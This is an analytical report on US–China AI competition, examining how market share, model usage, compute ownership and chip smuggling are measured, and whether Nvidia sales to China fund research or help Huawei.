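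These proportions weaken any argument for sales to China that relies on Sacks's target. About a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself. If Chinese makers supplied all of that tenth and American designers supplied everyone else, the American designers would sell nothing in China and still have about 90 percent of the market, more than the 80 percent that Sacks called winning.

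Export controls are one reason China's share is so small. If Chinese factories overcame their shortages, the country might install much more compute, and Huawei might export chips. But Chinese chips would have to reach a fifth of the world total before the American share fell below 80 percent, and Huawei's present output is far below that level.

Akimitsu cites a similar puzzle from ordinary trade. Between 1990 and 2014, product markets in the United States became more concentrated nationally and less concentrated locally. A regulator who looked at only one of these trends would have been wrong about the other.

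China's figures are also a poor guide to what Chinese customers want. Rui Ma, who founded the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips there still exceeds supply. When buyers take whatever chips they can get, a seller's share depends mostly on how many it can make and how many the U.S. and Chinese governments let it deliver. Nvidia's share could have been far higher than 34 percent, or close to zero, with no change in the quality of its chips. Its fall from 95 percent is therefore not evidence that customers came to prefer Huawei.

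### Downloads of models

Nobody counts the use of models as thoroughly as IDC counts chips. Analysts rely instead on downloads, tokens, users and spending, each of which covers only part of the world's use.

Chinese models look strongest when measured by downloads. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the site's downloads over a year, according to a Hugging Face report cited by Dong Jielin in Huxiu. By April 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models alone nearly a billion times.

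The 41 percent is a share of downloads of open-weight models only. Anthropic's customers can't download its closed models, so their use doesn't add to the total. If open-weight models did a quarter of the world's AI work (a hypothetical figure) and their use was proportional to downloads, the Chinese ones would do about 10 percent of the world's AI work.

Counting downloads usually overestimates how much a model is used. A company that starts a hundred servers may have each one download its own copy of the same model. Automated software tests can download a model every time a programmer changes a line of code. Researchers download several sizes of a model to compare them, then keep one or none. A family of models can therefore reach a billion downloads with far fewer than a billion users.

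Download counts can also understate a model's use, since a hosting company may download it once and then serve it to a million people. It is unclear which country should get credit for downloads of a Chinese model that an American start-up has retrained.

Downloads are still good evidence of which models programmers are trying out, though they can't show how much work a model does. A developer whose models nobody downloads is unlikely to have much influence on how others build.

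### Tokens and spending

Token counts measure actual use more closely. Public counts come mainly from routing platforms such as Vercel and OpenRouter, which let a programmer use many companies' models through a single account. According to figures Dong cites, DeepSeek was OpenRouter's largest supplier, with about 16.3 percent of tokens. On Vercel, Chinese open models together handled a third of tokens.

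The two percentages do not conflict, since one covers a single company and the other a whole group of models. But they cannot be added or averaged, because the platforms have different customers.

Neither set of customers is representative of AI users worldwide. People who sign up to a routing platform want to switch between models easily, and many are looking for the lowest price. A bank that has chosen one supplier has little need for a routing platform and will probably buy from the developer or through its usual cloud company. People who type questions into ChatGPT don't use a routing platform either. The platforms therefore oversample the customers most likely to try a cheap Chinese model. The programmers of a single popular application can also shift the shares by changing a setting.

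Tokens are also an uneven unit. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and some models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose one model solves a problem in 500 tokens and another needs 2,000 to reach the same solution. If both solve the same number of problems, the second model has 80 percent of the tokens and would be winning on Krishnan's measure.

Measuring spending partly avoids this problem because customers consider what an answer is worth to them. It also reverses the result. In Vercel's figures, Chinese open models account for a third of the tokens but less than 4 percent of the spending, so their average token cost at most about a twelfth as much as the average token from the other models. The gap exists partly because customers use the expensive models for harder and more valuable work, and partly because Chinese developers charge low prices to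 win users, which Dong thinks has reduced their profits.

Even the 4 percent probably overstates what Chinese companies earned, because some of that money may have gone to the American companies that host their models.

Revenue shares can also change even if customers keep using the same models. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's new prices took effect on 17 August, amid reports that several Chinese developers were raising theirs. If everyone had kept using the same models in the same amounts, the Chinese share of spending would have risen and OpenAI's would have fallen.

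### Users, and the use nobody sees

A count of users gives a schoolchild who asks one question a month the same weight as an engineer who has a dozen AI agents running all day. It is also a poor measure of revenue. OpenAI made Luna the default for people who use ChatGPT for free, and each of them counts as much as a paying user. Companies choose whether to publish daily, weekly or monthly figures, and the monthly figure is always the largest.

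Unlike any company's own data, a survey can cover many countries with the same question. But people usually don't know which model is behind the application they use. A programmer who uses Cursor may be relying on a model that began as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, yet she would tell a pollster that she uses an American product. Surveys are therefore much better at measuring how far AI has spread in a country than at measuring whose AI people there use.

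A common claim about start-ups is vague in the same way. It says that 80 percent of American start-ups use Chinese base models, which could mean 80 percent of all start-ups or only of those that build on open-weight models. If a quarter of start-ups build on open-weight models (again an invented figure), the second reading puts Chinese models in 20 percent of start-ups. "Use" is also vague, because it covers both a company that tested Qwen for an afternoon and one that runs its whole product on it. Until someone shows which companies the 80 percent covers, it deserves no weight as evidence of national market share.

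The largest gaps in the usage data are self-hosted models and use inside China. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, routing platforms don't record the tokens and the developer doesn't bill for them. A hospital or an army might choose this arrangement to keep its data in-house. American platforms also record almost none of the use inside China, because Chinese customers can go directly to Chinese applications and clouds. Both omissions make Chinese models look less used than they are.

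Data from Vercel and OpenRouter also miss much of the use of American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell most of their closed models through subscriptions and direct contracts that bypass both services. Measuring true world share of tokens would require the internal records of the American developers, the Chinese developers and every company that hosts an open model, all counted in the same way. Nobody has all these records, so there is no way to tell whether more American or Chinese use is missing.

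Akimitsu's concentration figures are useful for testing claims of dominance. They use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of the leading models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine companies of equal size would score. High-bandwidth memory, which three companies make, scores 4,174, and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor into one chip scores 8,100.

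No single developer dominates the use of models by this measure. A single country still could, because the index would be the same if all nine companies were American. But a government that wanted to use models to put pressure on customers would have to get several competing companies to act together.

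## What compute access and training capacity count

AI chips are physical objects and a handful of companies design nearly all of them, which helps in counting a country's computing power. But the total depends on whether each chip is assigned to a country by its designer, owner, location or user. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that belongs to SpaceX's AI company xAI and contains about 300,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX still owns the chips, which remain in Tennessee, but Anthropic now runs models on them.

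Both of those companies are American, so the deal changed nothing in a count by country. For Megaspeed, the Singapore company accused of directing Nvidia chips to China, the result depends heavily on what one counts. An American company designed the chips, a Singaporean one imported them, data centres in Southeast Asia housed them, and Chinese companies reportedly used them. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced $4.6 billion of these imports through trade and company records, and the true total is probably higher.

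### Designing, owning, hosting and using chips

If countries are ranked by the AI chips their companies design, the United States is first, China is a distant second and every other country is close to zero. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest designers, four of them American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese (Huawei). *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output at roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

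China ranks behind individual companies in ownership of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google owned about 25 percent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

China's share is larger when compute is counted by where it is hosted. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The gap shrinks again if one counts the electrical capacity of all data centres, including those without AI chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the United States at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and China at over 24, compared with 15 for the rest of Asia and the Pacific and 14 for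 Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, and they note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Counting cloud regions gives yet another result. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that the United States and China together hosted 49 public cloud regions with GPUs, while the rest of the world hosted 52. This count treats a region with a thousand chips the same as one with a hundred thousand.

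The ranking by use matters most for what a country's developers can build, but it has the least data. Epoch's estimates of use cover five American developers and no Chinese ones. China must rank higher by use than by ownership, because its companies rent chips abroad. Malaysia would rank lower by use than by hosting, since much of the compute it hosts serves foreigners.

None of the four rankings measures what a government controls. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain while Switzerland hosts one, and that Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnam hosts four. They warn that neither a company's headquarters nor its factories are enough to establish government control.

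### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Most public figures on compute trace back to Epoch AI. For its sales dataset, Epoch estimates chip numbers from financial data. For Nvidia, it takes the company's reported computing revenue, uses prices and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips of each type Nvidia sold, and checks the result against Nvidia's statements about shipments. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. In most of its 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The dataset counts all chips that makers have delivered, including any not yet installed, and doesn't subtract retired chips.

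Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides those sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the researchers run the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and publish the median. They credit a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it and don't track where it is. The figure for China covers chips sold to companies based there, but not smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent offshore.

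The imports dataset shows where chips are located. Epoch combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production, so the total includes chips China produces itself.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) relies heavily on electricity figures to estimate developers' computing capacity. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over several years: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Assuming a mix of Nvidia chips, Epoch converts the 2025 figure into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 17 times the number for 2023. For the other four developers, it combines financial filings, outside estimates and studies of individual data centres.

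The sales and owners datasets draw on the same underlying data. If Epoch has overestimated how many chips Nvidia sold, both will be too high, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is accurate.

All four also depend on the H100-equivalent, which ignores memory and the links between chips. In a big training run, each chip must keep exchanging results with thousands of others, and slow links leave it idle. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that includes both memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

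Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head are trying to make up for slower chips by building better complete systems, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). A third Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, has reported that its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures. Tests chosen by the manufacturer are poor evidence of general performance, but if Iluvatar's gains are real, rated chip speed would not reflect them, just as it would not reflect gains from better systems.

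A chip's rated speed also leaves out how mature its software is. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is immature.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Five figures for the gap between the two countries were in circulation in late 2026.

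| What the estimate counts | Date of the data | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies own, by rated speed | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| The same chips, by electrical power | End of 2025 | Not given | 11.5% |
| Chips that ended up in each country | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Large clusters known to researchers, by 16-bit speed | 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
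| "Compute capacity," with no method stated | November 2026 | Seven times China's | |

The two ownership figures cover the same chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch's ownership data but measures it in gigawatts because its focus is on electricity grids. *Compute Forecast* notes that this overstates China's share, since Chinese hardware does less computing with the same power. The two percentages imply that the chips Chinese companies own deliver about 40 percent as much rated speed per watt as everyone else's. The 11.5 percent figure is therefore useful for planning power stations but misleading as a measure of what China can train.

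Smuggling explains much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch estimates that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million. Its median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Including these raises China's share to between 8 and 9 percent. The world total stays the same because Nvidia's recorded sales already include the smuggled chips. The low and high ends of Epoch's smuggling estimate would put China's share at about 7 and 13 percent. Chips shipped in 2026, and those from Chinese makers outside Epoch's ownership data, such as Cambricon, may explain the rest of the gap.

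The 15 percent figure is the oldest, from a 2025 survey by Pilz and colleagues for Epoch AI, which Gomes cites. The survey covers only clusters that the researchers could find and verify, so it is more likely to undercount Chinese machines than to overcount them. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) who used Epoch's cluster data treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and China publishes little. The survey must have missed American machines too, and China's share depends on how much is missing from both countries' totals. The survey's age probably matters more than these gaps. Epoch says China's share of ownership has fallen over time, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a survey from early that year describes a much smaller industry.

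Dan Wang, writing for Freedom Frequency on 12 November 2026, gave no source for "roughly seven times." The number may come from Epoch's imports figures, published two weeks earlier, since 72 divided by 10 is 7.2. If so, it compares the computing power hosted in the two countries. Measured by ownership instead, the five American companies alone have about 13 times as much as all Chinese companies.

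Respectable sources put the American lead at 5 to 1, 7 to 1 and 13 to 1. All three ratios leave out chips rented in other countries, which makes them flawed measures of what Chinese developers can do.

### Chips rented abroad

According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models there on servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. The compute used to build these models would count as China's only in a measure based on who uses compute.

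Chinese companies' use of overseas computing power has since grown into an industry. Everlyn and colleagues forecast that the data-centre capacity Chinese cloud companies lease overseas will double between 2026 and 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. The forecast excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

Two gigawatts is slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies filled all two gigawatts of their leased space abroad with the same mix of chips, they would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents there, more than Epoch's estimates imply they had in China, including smuggled chips. This is an upper bound, since some of the space may be empty or hold ordinary servers. Even a third of that would roughly match Epoch's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China.

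The forecast may already be too high, because it dates from September, before the remote-access rule of November 2026. According to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, that rule requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, reports that by early December data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The article notes that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

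### Chips smuggled into China

There is no longer serious doubt that smuggling happens. Jensen Huang conceded it to the Senate, and American prosecutors have brought large cases. FDD (2026) describes an indictment of three people connected to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, for allegedly conspiring to send Chinese customers $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. An indictment is an accusation, but prosecutors have to back it with evidence about particular shipments.

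The total is much harder to establish. Early estimates relied on advertisements. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated from the sellers' claims that about 100,000 H100s were in stock at the end of 2024. CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable," and sellers can advertise chips they don't have. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions a later estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

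Nanos and colleagues give the largest figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, and support it with trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because Chinese customs officers record where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia.

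The mismatch is good evidence that servers reach China indirectly, but weak evidence of what they contain. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, and a legal server that passes through Malaysia creates the same discrepancy. To distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, Nanos and colleagues use prices. Dividing value by units for the Malaysian and Indonesian routes gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which they regard as possible only for AI hardware. The average rose sharply in 2026. They put the total value for that year at $11 billion or more.

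The price argument is fairly strong. A server usually has eight chips, and eight H20s would cost only about $90,000 at 2025 prices, so legal Nvidia chips can't easily explain an average server price of $400,000. But the average doesn't show how many of the servers were expensive.

The $11 billion also does not account for all of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 per server, it buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. If all of them were Blackwells at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would total 550,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity. The rest has to come from earlier years or from SemiAnalysis's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest flow is re-exports from the United States, and they offer the details to subscribers. SemiAnalysis profits when people believe its private data reveal what public data can't, which is a reason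 for caution about the part outsiders can't check.

At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is twice Epoch's median but within its range, and Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis's figure covers only the power drawn by the chips, the total would be closer to 2.7 million, because data centres draw about twice as much power as the chips inside them.

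In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz uses the same kind of statistics more cautiously, comparing China's and Malaysia's records of trade on a single route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. She concludes only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling worth about $3 billion.

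The uncertainty matters a lot when comparing developers, because smuggled chips could multiply what a single Chinese company has. It matters less when comparing countries, since even 2.7 million H100-equivalents would be little more than half of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

### From a country's total to one developer's capacity

Producing a frontier model takes frontier training capacity, which is one developer's ability to gather enough chips, power, data and staff, and no developer can use all of its country's chips. Barath Harithas objected to national totals for this reason.

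Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs just under 1 million and SpaceXAI about 600,000. The order at the top is uncertain, because DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million. The five together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but it says around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the other half also runs services such as recommendations.

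On these estimates, OpenAI alone had about as much compute as all of China, even counting smuggled chips. China's compute is divided among many companies. Everlyn and colleagues find that ByteDance, the largest tenant, occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. If ByteDance also had a fifth of the AI chips, which is only a guess, it would have had under 400,000 H100-equivalents in China, less than a quarter of OpenAI's total.

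Single sites show the difference more directly. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They examined its cooling equipment in satellite images, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had so few cooling towers. From the type, size and number of cooling units on four buildings in the other zones, they calculated that the equipment inside could draw 286 megawatts.

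They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, water vapour hung above a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghosts around the fans showed that the blades were moving. Three buildings showed such signs, and the fourth looked likely to open in December 2026.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, they estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. About 32,000 of Nvidia's B300s would provide the same computing power.

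Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Cottier and Bye searched for bigger sites in China and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building designed for 100,000 of Huawei's newer chips should open.

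The site also supports the earlier inference about power. It provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 920 at OpenAI's data centres. China's spare electricity partly offsets this disadvantage, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips.

### The size of a training run

How much calculation a set of chips can do follows from one formula:

operations = chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

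Utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or other chips, and when hardware fails. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation. Each is rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the run performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

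In three days, this cluster would pass 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

The speed in the formula depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch rates Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ each. The 10¹⁵ in the example is the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and slower to multiply. A developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would get 6 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days.

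Under the example's assumptions, Horinger could complete the run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in about 111 days, while Colossus 2 would need eight. If weaker software held Horinger to 25 percent utilisation (an invented figure), the run would take nearly six months, which is slow but possible. By this arithmetic, China already has sites large enough for a training run of this size but lacks the capacity to do many of them. SpaceX could do eleven such runs in a row on Colossus 2 in a single quarter.

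Chips and time are interchangeable only within limits, which the formula doesn't show. A developer that trains for three years will release a model whose methods are three years old. And 100,000 chips spread across ten cities aren't equivalent to 100,000 in one building, because the links between cities are much slower than those inside a data centre. A national total doesn't reflect this difference, and the formula does so only if one lowers the utilisation.

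### Research, training and inference

A developer can't devote all its chips to one training run. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development, which includes training, and about half for inference, serving around a billion users. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that compute went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs for released models. Epoch sees the same pattern at other developers.

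If a company owned exactly the 100,000 chips in the example and divided them as OpenAI did, 50,000 would serve users and more than 25,000 would run experiments. Fewer than 25,000 would be left for the final run, which would take at least a year instead of 90 days. The company could stop serving users or skip the experiments to free up chips. But it needs the revenue from users, and without experiments it would risk a very expensive run on untested methods.

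Other American companies face a different competition for chips, between frontier AI and their existing products. By outside estimates, Meta divided its compute about equally in mid-2025 between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, then shifted more towards AI late in the year. The advertising systems earn the money that pays for the rest of its computing.

A developer's compute total leaves out inference that other companies run on its models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, and counting the chips it uses for this would raise OpenAI's compute by about 25 percent. Epoch excludes those chips because OpenAI doesn't control them, though OpenAI gets part of the revenue. Chinese developers of open-weight models leave even more of their inference to other companies. When Amazon serves a DeepSeek model, the inference runs on American-owned chips,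 and DeepSeek can keep its own chips for research. Even an accurate estimate of China's compute would miss this outside capacity.

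## Whether sales pay for the technical lead

Companies pay for much of their research from their earnings, so supporters of market share argue that a country that sells more AI technology will also build better AI technology. In the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), Ron Wright, who co-founded a coalition of AI businesses, argues that American companies need global sales to finance research, and that competitors will take any market they leave. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) likewise argues that if Chinese companies captured the world market, they would earn enough revenue and collect enough data to out-innovate American ones.

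For chip sales in China, the argument is that Nvidia would spend the extra revenue on research it would not otherwise do, and that Huawei loses revenue when a Chinese company buys from Nvidia.

### Nvidia's revenue and its research

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, slightly more than double what it made a year earlier, although its share of the Chinese market had been shrinking. China bought $2.4 billion worth of its Hopper data-centre products, the generation that includes the H200, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Those purchases made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

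Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* puts China's share of sales for the previous quarter below 1 percent, or less than $900 million. Sales that small suggest that many of the 678,000 Nvidia chips IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026 were cheaper than the H20 or came from resellers' stocks.

Wright could reply that Nvidia would have earned even more with full access to China. Its accounts give a rough idea of what it would have done with the money. Nvidia (2026) published these figures for the three months to late July:

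| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $46.7 billion | $96.2 billion |
| Research and development | $4.3 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Research as a share of revenue | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| Share buybacks and dividends | $10.0 billion | $25.8 billion |

As the argument predicts, Nvidia spent more on research when it sold more. But its research spending rose by 64 percent while its revenue rose by 106 percent. For each extra dollar of revenue, research spending rose by less than 6 cents. Payments to shareholders, meanwhile, rose by almost $16 billion.

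Before the export controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If it had again provided a fifth in the quarter to October 2026, with sales elsewhere unchanged, Nvidia's revenue would have been about $26 billion higher. At the same 6 cents per dollar, Nvidia would have spent about $1.5 billion more on research. It could have paid for that research by cutting the $28.1 billion it returned to shareholders that quarter by about 5 percent. Lack of money evidently did not limit Nvidia's research. The revenue argument would be more convincing for a chip designer with thin profits, or for Nvidia itself after a slump.

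Nvidia's revenue also supports American AI outside the company. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI developers. Sales in China could in principle pay for more of these investments. But Kress described the sum as a small fraction of the cash Nvidia expected to have left after expenses over the same period, so here too the company had more cash than it was investing.

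### Whether a sale to China replaces another sale

The $1.5 billion estimate assumes that each chip sold in China is an additional chip sold. In August 2026, Kress told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's growth doubling the following year, but Nvidia expected revenue to grow by only about 70 percent in the financial year ending in January 2028 because it couldn't get enough supply. When supply is the limit, a Chinese order delays another customer's chips instead of adding to the total Nvidia can deliver, and that customer is probably in the United States or an allied country.

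Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that demand exceeds supply, but the claim weakens its case for selling to China. The company has also backed the claim with commitments to suppliers, which it reports rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly to secure memory. In November, Nvidia announced agreements with two suppliers to expand capacity for substrates, the layers that connect a chip package to a circuit board. A company has little reason to commit this much to parts it could easily buy later.

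Each chip Nvidia sells to China might still reduce its sales elsewhere by less than one chip, because Nvidia could sell chips it already had in stock or use older production lines that couldn't make its newest products. This applies only partly to the H200, which needs the same generation of high-bandwidth memory as Blackwell chips.

If American customers had chips sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity, Nvidia could sell to China without making them wait. Huang told investors that customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. But Kress said every cloud Nvidia serves was fully using its chips, and she expected supply to remain the bottleneck at least until January 2028.

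Supply can increase somewhat. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October was 7 percent above the $108 billion it had forecast, and that it also raised its forecast for the following financial year. Part of that increase may come from higher prices, because Nvidia also changed its pricing to cover rising costs.

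Kress added that shipments of Hopper chips were lowering Nvidia's overall profit margin. So during a memory shortage, Nvidia would probably earn less by making H200s for China than by using the same memory for newer chips. Those sales could slightly reduce the profits that are supposed to pay for research.

### What limits Huawei

Sriram Krishnan argued that chip sales to China take revenue from Huawei, which assumes that Huawei could have supplied those customers instead. The evidence suggests that Huawei already has more customers than it can serve. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei based its forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026 on existing orders for the Ascend 950PR.

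Suppose Chinese companies want 4 million AI chips in a year and Chinese makers can supply 2.5 million. Nvidia could sell 1.5 million chips before any Chinese maker had unsold chips. Some buyers might cancel their Huawei orders because they prefer Nvidia, but others would buy those chips. Nvidia would therefore have to add a great deal to Chinese compute before it reduced Huawei's sales.

Huawei's own forecast gives little sign that Nvidia's absence will let it charge more for each chip. Combined with Epoch AI's production estimates, the forecast implies that revenue per chip will fall from about $9,400 in 2025 to $8,000 in 2026. The two years aren't fully comparable, because half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs, which have cheaper memory. Huawei might also have had to charge even less if it faced more competition.

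Experts disagree about which shortage is holding Huawei back. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China's main short-term bottleneck is its capacity to manufacture advanced chips. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese factories have to print each fine pattern in several passes, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Epoch AI instead considers high-bandwidth memory the binding limit in 2026.

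Both shortages are real, but Huawei had a way around the first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Huawei could use these dies in 2025 only if it had enough memory to go with them. The Ascend 950 relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the chip's dies smaller. A single defect can ruin a die, so a factory with many defects gets more working dies by making them smaller.

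Estimates of Huawei's production have varied widely:

| Source of the estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | | |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | | |
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
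| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

The Council's high case, which it called "very aggressive", turned out to be about right for 2025. Epoch AI and IDC both later put the number at about 800,000 chips, whereas SemiAnalysis had expected memory to limit Huawei to 300,000 at most. These misses are a good reason to distrust low forecasts of Chinese production, but they don't change the comparison with Nvidia much. Even in its high case, the Council estimated that Huawei would produce only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025.

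Much of this production also depended on supplies that Huawei can't easily replace. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. It divides Huawei's 1.5 million chips for that year by the memory they need:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use slower memory that a Chinese company could supply.
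- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs use the rest of the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 more 950DTs use smuggled memory.

Fewer than a third of the 750,000 chips with high-bandwidth memory use memory made in China. More revenue wouldn't quickly change this. Huawei could outbid Cambricon or Alibaba for Chinese memory, but that would move chips from one Chinese company to another. In the short run, Krishnan's claim that sales to China slow Huawei down has little support.

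### Whether a protected market builds a stronger rival

The argument is stronger over several years. A memory factory costs billions and takes years to build, so its investors need to believe it will have customers when it opens. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Chinese chipmakers can count on having customers there.

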